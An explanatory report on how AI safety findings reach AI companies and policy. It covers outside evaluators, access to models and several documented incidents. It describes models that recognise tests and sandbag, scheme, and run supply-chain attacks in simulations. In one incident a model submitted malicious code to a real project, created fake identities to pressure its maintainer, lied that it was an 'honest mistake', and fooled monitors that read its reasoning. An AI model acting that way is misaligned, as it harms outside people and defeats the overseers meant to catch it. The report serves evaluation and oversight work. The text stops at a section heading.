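# Turning AI safety research into action at AI companies and in public policy

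## What does turning AI safety research into action involve, and who does it?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Universities, non-profit institutes and governments do some of this research, and the companies that build the systems do a good deal of it. Turning it into action means using the results to reduce the risk, for example by retraining a model, setting a company rule or passing a law.

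People who find a risk usually can't reduce it themselves. A researcher at an institute can show that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when a user words the request cleverly, but can't retrain the chatbot, delay its release or fine its maker. Only governments and frontier developers have those powers. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

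Outsiders don't find everything, and AI companies already hold a lot of knowledge about risk. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities wrote about two thirds of the papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected far more citations than any of the universities did. The companies also keep the records an outsider would most want to see, including user logs and incident reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which covers 186 reports by developers and 183 later evaluations, found that outsiders test for social harms more thoroughly, but only developers can report on training data, costs and infrastructure. Within the companies, the safety researcher who spots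 a problem often doesn't decide whether the model ships.

### From a finding to an effect

A finding is one specific result about a model or developer, such as a safeguard that fails under testing. A mitigation is a change that lowers a risk, such as retraining a model, adding a safeguard, or restricting access. Turning a finding into a mitigation that works takes five steps. The finding has to reach someone with authority, and that person has to believe it. Then someone has to decide what to change, staff have to carry out the decision, and someone has to check the result.

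Take an invented case. An evaluator discovers that a new model, which normally refuses to help with cyberattacks, will help if the user spreads the request over several harmless-looking messages. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of success once the step before it has succeeded. Out of 100 findings like this one, 70 reach the manager who can hold up the release, 49 convince that manager, 34 lead to a decision to retrain, 24 end in actual retraining, and 17 end with a second test showing that the hole has closed:

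0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

In this example, five findings in six lead to no confirmed result, even though nobody is especially negligent. Some of those findings may have led to fixes that work but that nobody checked. Making one of the five steps certain to succeed raises the share with a confirmed result only to 24%, while giving all five a 90% chance of success raises it to 59%. An institute that improves only the clarity of its reports should therefore expect a modest gain.

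The 70% figure is made up. The closest measured equivalent comes from social science. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) surveyed academics at 55 Canadian universities about what had become of their research from the previous five years, and sorted the 1,229 usable answers onto a six-rung ladder.

| What happened to the research | Scholars who got this far | Share of those on the rung below |
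|---|---|---|
| The scholar sent results to practitioners | 868 | 71% |
| Practitioners read and understood them | 800 | 92% |
| Practitioners cited them | 630 | 79% |
| Practitioners tried to adopt them | 534 | 85% |
| The results influenced a decision | 460 | 86% |
| The results led to an application | 412 | 90% |

A third of the scholars reached the top rung, but the rate for any single study is presumably a good deal lower, because the scholars rated themselves, an answer of "sometimes" counted as a pass, and each was describing five years of work. The biggest loss came at the bottom rung, where 361 people hadn't regularly sent their results to anyone who might use them. The best predictor of climbing was how receptive the researchers thought users were, which mattered on five of the six rungs. Whether researchers had set out to serve users' needs didn't predict climbing on any rung.

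The paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists three obstacles for outsiders reporting flaws in AI systems: no culture of reporting, few channels for disclosure, and no legal protection for the people who do the testing.

The chain also assumes that somebody makes a decision. Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied what happens to research after it is delivered, had reason to doubt this. In the 1960s the US government asked her to evaluate a "War on Poverty" programme. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back (Dale, 2003, *In Conversation*). In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, she told her colleagues to stop writing as if for a benevolent despot. She argued that policy comes out of bargaining among many people with different interests, and that quite often nobody consciously decides at all. Various offices take small steps, each step closes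 off some options, and the result looks like a decision only in retrospect.

In her 1979 paper on the same theme, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, Weiss wrote that a study settles a policy question only through an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, reach those people while they are still working on the problem, and not conflict with strong political interests.

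In theory, research can influence a frontier developer more easily than it could influence Washington in the 1960s. Releasing a model is a specific decision with a date, and many developers have written down in advance what evidence would change it. They do this in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, which the AI companies fund, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer applies mitigations, evaluates how well they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it trains further or releases the model. A framework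 therefore sets when this judgment is made but leaves it to the developer.

The last step is checking whether a finding led to action. An obvious place for an outsider to look for signs of this is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Evaluators who test before release may receive an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a given point in training, while the developer carries on training. A weakness they found may then disappear from the final model for unrelated reasons, or survive a fix that seemed to work, so only testing the released version can show whether it is still there.

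### Who does the work

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices. METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Third-party evaluators can provide evidence about a particular model, sometimes before its release, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to get it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them, and refers to "inviting" the experts, which reflects the company's control over access.

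Outside evaluators are gaining some access to AI companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key companies have committed to letting evaluators see their operations. This points towards embedded assessments, where outsiders work inside a developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR has already published a report based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing the companies' approval. Evaluators have also drawn suspicion as they have become more prominent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement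 that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety.

Government institutes do similar testing, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also do general research. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports that the UK institute and three universities reviewed more than 440 benchmarks, the standard tests behind most claims about AI, and found weaknesses in almost all of them. Government institutes can speak directly to ministers and officials, but they don't automatically have any power over a model's release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that the British and American institutes' access to models depended at the time on voluntary commitments from the companies.

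The American position has since become unclear. Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government now has an unpublished framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. A freedom-of-information request and lawsuit produced 132 pages of records, which Marcus thinks revealed the framework only "very partly".

Policy research groups mostly leave the testing to others and turn technical results into proposals that officials could adopt. For example, *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how models are getting harder to test because they can recognise a test. Its requests to policymakers include minimum standards to keep models' written reasoning readable, and proper access for independent evaluators, since Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous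 testing. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) replied to a White House consultation with *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed, among other things, that developers report training runs above a certain size and that sellers of computing power verify the identity of their largest customers.

No one is obliged to respond to such proposals. Six months after publishing recommendations on safeguards for generative AI, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the public policies of six major developers and found that none had made the recommended changes.

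The remaining organisations don't need access to models. The Future of Life Institute publishes ratings of companies' safety practices, hoping that bad grades will embarrass them. ControlAI, an advocacy group, argues for regulation to lawmakers and the public. Some people in AI safety think the field got involved in politics late. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, lists a history of ignoring policy among the more common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes, though the interviewees reached no consensus.

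### Fifteen levers

Wehner (2025), in *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies*, offers a handy map of the channels these organisations can use. The list covers direct influence on a company and its staff, and it leaves out intermediate steps such as shaping public opinion. It falls into four groups. (Wehner's own name for the persuasion group is "Improve Decisions".)

| Group | Levers | One of Wehner's examples |
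|---|---|---|
| Direct work | Join the company; build something it can use; collaborate with it | A tool for monitoring what AI agents do |
| Governance | Regulate; sue; set standards | The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI |
| Persuasion | Convince staff with evidence; spread ideas; set social expectations | Research on the weaknesses of a safety method |
| Economic pressure | Invest; sell to the company; buy from it; compete with it; change whom it can hire; insure it | SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, conditional on a new governance structure |

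Wehner says that the list took a day's thought and that it does not measure how well any of these work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance* surveys the literature on similar topics, actor by actor.

Research is the main input to only a few of the levers on the list, chiefly building tools, collaborating, setting standards and convincing staff. Most of the others involve an extra step because someone else has to use the research first, such as a legislator who wants a reason for a bill, a claimant who needs proof of negligence or an insurer setting a price.

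Some ways of influencing AI companies have also failed in the past. An early investment in OpenAI allowed the funder Open Philanthropy to nominate a board member. This seemed good value until the board suspended the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the resulting dispute within days. Wehner concludes that the influence wasn't worth $30 million. At today's valuations, few safety organisations could afford a similar investment. Collaboration costs less, but Wehner warns that a partner may have to trade off honest communication against a good relationship with the company. It may also contribute to safety-washing, the use of safety work or outside evaluators to look responsible without reducing risk.

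### Three uses of research

A company or ministry can be said to "use" research when the research helps its people decide, changes how they think, or justifies a decision they have already made. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces this standard distinction, which owes much to Weiss, to several people working in the 1970s. Robert Rich, who studied American federal officials, called use "instrumental" when an official could document the specific decision that the knowledge had served, and "conceptual" when it influenced the official's thinking without any identifiable action. Weiss developed the second idea under the name "enlightenment". Karin Knorr added "symbolic" use, in which officials publicly cite data to support a choice they made on other grounds, or announce a study to look busy while they postpone acting.

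Weiss thought research usually mattered by changing how people think. In a 1977 article that Conaway quotes in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, she wrote that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, seems intended to influence officials in this way. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the second edition makes no specific policy recommendations and aims to give decision-makers a base of evidence. Weiss openly acknowledged the hazards of this kind of enlightenment: wrong generalisations spread the same way as right ones, and sensational results spread most easily.

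The boundaries between the uses are blurry, and the same study can be used in all three ways within a week. Alkin and King quote an illustration by Pelz, another researcher of the period. If evidence persuades someone to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If that person has already chosen B and the evidence strengthens their belief in it, the use is conceptual. If they then show the evidence to a committee to defend B, the use is symbolic.

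For AI safety, the distinction matters most when someone tries to count successes. A developer that retrains a model because of an evaluator's finding may say so in the system card, so the change can be counted. A change in how its executives think about risk may take years to show and leave no document. A developer that had already settled on a release and then cited a favorable evaluation to support it leaves a public record much like that of the developer that retrained its model. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* relies on public evidence of company responses. Any study that does so has to tell changes prompted by an evaluation from decisions that had already been made, and will mostly miss changes in executives' thinking.

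## How does an outside finding become a fix inside an AI company?

An outside finding usually becomes a fix in eight steps. The evaluator and the company agree on a scope and sign a contract. The company gives the evaluator access to a model before its release, and the evaluator tests it and reports privately. The company then ranks the findings by severity, chooses a mitigation, arranges a second test and mentions the work in its system card. The evaluator controls the testing and the report, while the company controls most of the rest, including the release date.

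### From contract to system card

The contract sets what the evaluator may look at, who may see the results and how long the work lasts. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which the two can extend. The agreement lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. Evaluators seldom report on areas outside their brief, so a narrow contract produces fewer findings.

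Next the evaluator needs access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested pre-release snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Developers normally run a model with classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or actions, but they may switch these off for a trusted tester. The tester can then see what the model would attempt by itself, rather than what an ordinary user could get out of it with the filters on.

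UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, an ideal that UK AISI said it was still working towards. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. In the second, staff devise new attacks by hand and experts probe the model for another week or two. The third adds full expert teams and sometimes trials with human users, and can take several weeks. Each tier starts only if the one before it produces a worrying result, so the best evidence on the most serious problems arrives after a month or more, when the company has the least time to act on it.

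The evaluator then writes a report, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains what it should contain. The report should state which of three claims the test supports: that a model can do something when given as much help as possible, that a safeguard holds against a certain kind of attacker, or that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. It should also give the exact version of the model, the budget and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model with tools and memory. These details can change the result a lot. When UK AISI raised the budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

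OpenAI also lists five ways a score can mislead. The model may exploit a flaw in the scoring, refuse the task, recall the answers from its training, face a task that nobody could solve, or do badly on purpose. METR ran into the first problem when it tested GPT-5.4. The model seemed able to handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers threw out the successes that came from gaming the test.

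These checks inform the severity ranking, which depends on how bad the outcome is and how cheaply an attacker can reach it. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If one attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, an attacker pays *c/p* on average for each success. At $5 a try, an attack that works only 2% of the time costs an average of $250 per success, which many criminals can afford.

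The playbook gives much less detail about OpenAI's own role. The company lists four things it does to support evaluators: it shares advice on getting the best performance out of its models, asks for a baseline run with its coding agent Codex, provides the models' written reasoning where a test requires it, and researches harnesses. None of these concerns what OpenAI will do with a finding or how quickly it will act.

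### Which fix, and whose agreement

A company can respond to a finding in several ways, and some need approval from far more people than others. Companies differ in who signs off, so the last column below lists the people who would normally have to agree to each response.

| Fix | What changes | Who normally has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | The text that tells the model what it may do | The team that runs the product |
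| Filters and monitors | Software around the model that blocks or flags its actions | The safeguards team, plus the product team, whose customers suffer from false alarms |
| Retraining | The model itself | The researchers in charge of training, and whoever owns the release date |
| Restricted or delayed release | Who can use the model, and when | Senior executives |
| New tests and working rules | What the company checks before its next release | Safety and security staff, and any outside partners the rules bind |

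A company can clarify the model's instructions or improve its filters with few approvals, but neither changes the model's tendencies. Retraining can, but it is slow and uses staff and computing power that the next model also needs. It can also introduce new faults, so the company has to repeat tests the model already passed. An evaluator whose only contact is on the safety team will find it much easier to get a filter adjusted than a launch postponed.

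### Why one result is not enough

A test score from after a fix means little without the score from before it. Suppose a company reports that its new model attacks outsiders in 1% of tests. That is an improvement if the old model did so in 60%, but if the old rate was also 1%, the fix did not lower it. The earlier score also shows how much danger would return if the fix failed, which matters because a model that is harmless only with filters is less safe than one that is harmless without them.

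The second test needs new tasks as well as the old ones. Otherwise a company can train the model on the exact cases in the report until it passes, without fixing similar cases. For much the same reason, UK AISI keeps the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities separate from the ones it scores.

A harder problem is that models can recognise tests. Say a model misbehaves in a share *m* of the situations it takes for real, always behaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of its tests. The tester will then see misbehaviour at this rate:

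observed rate = *m* × (1 − *r*)

If *m* and *r* are both 10%, the tester sees 9%. If training then raises *r* to 90% without changing *m*, the tester sees 1%. The test result improves ninefold, but the model behaves the same way for users as it did before.

### Government tests of OpenAI's models

UK AISI's test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5 shows the early steps working. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cybersecurity requests that the model should refuse, and the institute's experts found a single method that got prohibited answers across the set, including during multi-step tasks. OpenAI described this result in its May 2026 playbook as a lesson in how hard testers should try to break safeguards. It did not say there what it had changed or whether the institute had retested the safeguards. UK AISI had written earlier that developers "could" use its feedback on specific attacks to strengthen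 their safeguards. At that time it was also starting joint tests with its American counterpart, now called CAISI.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and that work includes a before-and-after comparison. The concern was supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the whole cybersecurity exercise, so nothing Astra did could affect a real system. The institute ran the exercise with the cyber classifiers off to see what the model would attempt.

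In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In the ten scenarios most likely to set off an attack, UK AISI then told Astra more plainly that anything not on the list of targets was off limits. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

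Clear instructions evidently help but aren't enough. The institute ran this experiment itself, so the result is useful to anyone writing instructions for Astra but isn't evidence that OpenAI changed the model. Another detail in Constantin's account suggests a different fix. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. The simulation always sent back the same kind of canned reply, which left the decision to Astra. In some runs, Astra took this reply as consent even after noting that no human had written it. A company that uses such agents might do well to have a person answer these requests.

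The finding did get into the public documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on UK AISI's alignment tests and another on its tests of how well people can monitor the model. The institute published its own report 25 days later. It is unclear how well the result predicts Astra's behaviour outside a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the institute, reports that Astra's reasoning dismissed the outputs of its tools as fabricated in 89% of runs. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation might behave worse than usual because nobody can get hurt, or better because somebody is probably watching.

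### Apollo Research and training against scheming

Scheming means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In 2025 Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on training models against it. The fix in such a project is retraining, and the natural evidence that it worked is a fall in covert behaviour between tests run before and after the training. But the same fall would appear if the training had mainly taught the models to recognise Apollo's tests.

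Apollo's later work on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, gives a sense of how big this problem can be. Apollo tested the model in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, which would give a scheming model a reason to do badly. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on another task, so it passed when judged only by its behaviour.

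But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The good scores could therefore mean that the model doesn't deliberately underperform, or that it noticed what Apollo was looking for. Apollo could see this only because it had access to the reasoning, which OpenAI has given Apollo and METR since GPT-5.

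One partial remedy is to count separately the runs in which the model shows no suspicion. That leaves fewer runs to analyze, and it relies on the model writing down its suspicions. In a footnote to the playbook, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment at all.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

The best-documented case began by accident in July 2026, when UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the tests covered seven models over 122 runs, with open internet access and no classifiers, to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its machines. They found that in 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude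 Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when reviewers objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the code. The institute halted all the runs within an hour of the alert and found that they had caused no harm, though it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

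#### Repairing the test

UK AISI had to repair its own test as well as report on the model. Faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and the runs had no live monitoring. The institute promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a permitted solution. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

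Outsiders mostly criticised the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring" (*AI agents went rogue again*). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

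#### Why the model attacked

Repairing the model was harder because it first required working out why the model had attacked. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its first public statement that it would investigate and work with the institute. The two then shared their findings as they went. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group read redacted ones. Each organisation published its own analysis on 23 October.

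Mythos 5 might have mistaken its targets for part of the exercise, since it called them "personas" in its reasoning. To check this, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked it about the situation.

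After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it outright not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

So ignorance explains little of this. The institute's preferred explanation is motivated reasoning, in which a model's arguments lean towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects have one too.

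#### What Anthropic changed

After the UK test, Anthropic announced changes that address the same faults, but its September assessment does not document the UK finding as their cause. The assessment explicitly excludes the UK incident and presents the changes as a response to four others, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests built by a different partner. One of the four involved Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that it had added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks, including an exercise with no permitted solution. It had also extended its monitoring, tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

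Anthropic checked some of its mitigations against the past incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated, the same error that had led to the attack.

#### How newer models did

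The institute turned the incident into a test that anyone with access to the models can repeat. It wrote 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
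| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Where no events were observed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a common rule of thumb for 300 independent runs. The limit may be higher here, because each scenario appeared three times and the runs were not fully independent. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before the end.

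A company that had retested only with the 100 scenarios, where the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, would have thought the problem nearly solved, but other tests gave worse results. In Anthropic's own replication of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took such actions roughly 30% of the time, though only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. When the institute replayed the UK incident from the middle of the attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued it, while Opus 5.5 never did. It may be easier for a model to continue an attack than to start one.

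According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Claude models' reasoning did.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 were just as dangerous as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognise a test, and harmless whenever it succeeded. By the earlier formula, it would have to recognise about 99.5% of the tests to bring the observed rate down to 0.3%. Recognition alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the drop, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Some of the improvement is probably real,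 but nobody can yet say how much.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it admits that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. METR is to review both sets of incidents independently.

### What helps a finding get through

In all three cases, the finding went to a company that could change the model, and the testers could rerun their test on a later model. The ability to rerun the test mattered more. UK AISI's single alarming transcript from July could have remained an anecdote about one model and a badly configured exercise. Once it was expanded into 100 scenarios, the test produced a result for Mythos 5 that Anthropic's later models had to improve on, and it showed that OpenAI's newest model had a similar problem.

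The value of access before release varies more from case to case. It gave UK AISI the chance to warn OpenAI about Astra before the public could use it, but Mythos 5 had been in use since June when it attacked the software project in July. Access to a version without filters exposed Mythos 5's behaviour, and access to its full reasoning made that behaviour understandable. Early access mainly gives a company time for slower fixes. A company that learns of a fault after release can still add a filter quickly, but its customers will be using the faulty model while the company retrains it.

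None of these accounts links a specific finding to a specific change in a model and reports scores on the same test before and after the change. The Mythos 5 case includes the finding, the change, and both scores, but doesn't link them. Only the company has the information to do that, and it could do so in two sentences of a system card.

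## How much access do outside researchers get, and on what terms?

Outside researchers' access ranges from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the developer's office. In most of the cases above, the company let testers use a model but did not tell them how it had trained the model or how its own staff used it. The table lists the main levels of access.

| Access | What the researcher gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
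|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The released product, under the company's terms of service | What any customer could make the product do | How the model behaves without filters; unreleased models |
| Checkpoint testing | A saved version of the model over a remote interface, sometimes without filters | Dangerous abilities and bad tendencies, often before release | What happened earlier in training; how the company uses and monitors the model |
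| Internal models and documents | The company's strongest models, its internal reports and its answers to questions | Risks from models that the public can't use | Anything the company's account leaves out |
| Embedded assessment | Systems, staff and documents inside the company | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Anything outside the agreed scope |

A researcher with a customer account can show that a product gives dangerous instructions or deceives its users. But when the product refuses a request, the researcher can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

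OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. In September 2025 Apollo Research found evidence that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on purpose in some tests, and strong evidence that it recognised them as tests. Two months later Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data and pretended to have finished tasks, but probably couldn't cause a catastrophe by scheming. These results are useful for understanding a model, but they don't show how the company's own staff were using it or whether somebody would have noticed it misbehaving.

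A company can also withdraw this kind of access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that neither company would give UK AISI its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. UK AISI found serious faults in both companies' models that year.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning, and they answered detailed questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than a particular release, so it could cover models that might never reach the public. But it had to take much of what the companies told it on trust.

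A review based only on documents is even weaker. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak arguments in it but would struggle to notice facts it leaves out.

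### Testing without permission

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and have to use the public product. But a good safety test looks like abuse. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, a researcher has to ask it to, which the company's terms of service generally forbid. The company may then suspend the account, which prevents the researcher from finishing the study or checking later whether the company fixed the fault. A researcher who publishes a successful attack also publishes proof of having broken the terms. Even if no company ever sues, a university's lawyers may advise against taking the risk.

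In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. An open letter asked companies to adopt it. The legal part would cover research that follows accepted rules for disclosing weaknesses, and the technical part would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. The letter's signatories wanted independent reviewers to decide who counts as a researcher, so that companies couldn't pick their own critics.

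Computer security already has a similar protection for outside researchers. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and promise not to take legal action, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The comparison is imperfect, because a criminal could claim to be testing a chatbot while collecting instructions for a weapon. A company therefore has a decent reason to check who is asking.

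Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the obstacles they face and makes three proposals. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for the people who look for them. The second is that every developer should run a disclosure programme that accepts many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and protects those who report them. The third is a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. The third looks the hardest to carry out, because somebody has to run the system and rival companies have to join it.

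A safe harbour would help independent researchers a lot, but it would only protect the access customers already have. It wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models or the company's monitoring.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The main model involved was an unreleased internal one. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

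Training can also change a model in ways that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the share of cases where it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may also stop writing about a hidden aim while still pursuing it. An evaluator who has only the finished model can't observe either change as it happens or look for the training data that caused it.

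Company practices are harder still to judge from outside. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity. But it was not running the monitors that read models' reasoning on the tests that led to the break-in. A company can accurately report high overall coverage and still not monitor the activity that matters most. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements.

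*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by GovAI and three researchers from other institutions, argues that embedding evaluators can also be safer for the company. An evaluator who works in the office on a company laptop doesn't need login details that a thief could steal over the internet. A team that already knows the systems can also start investigating sooner when something goes wrong. Other industries have long had embedded inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and US slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. The law requires companies to admit those inspectors, but AI evaluators currently need the company's permission.

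Companies have some reasons to hesitate before embedding outside evaluators. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets and later take a job with a competitor, although employees can do that too. A court may also demand an evaluator's records. One US court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, a company that embeds evaluators takes on legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

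### Three weeks at Anthropic

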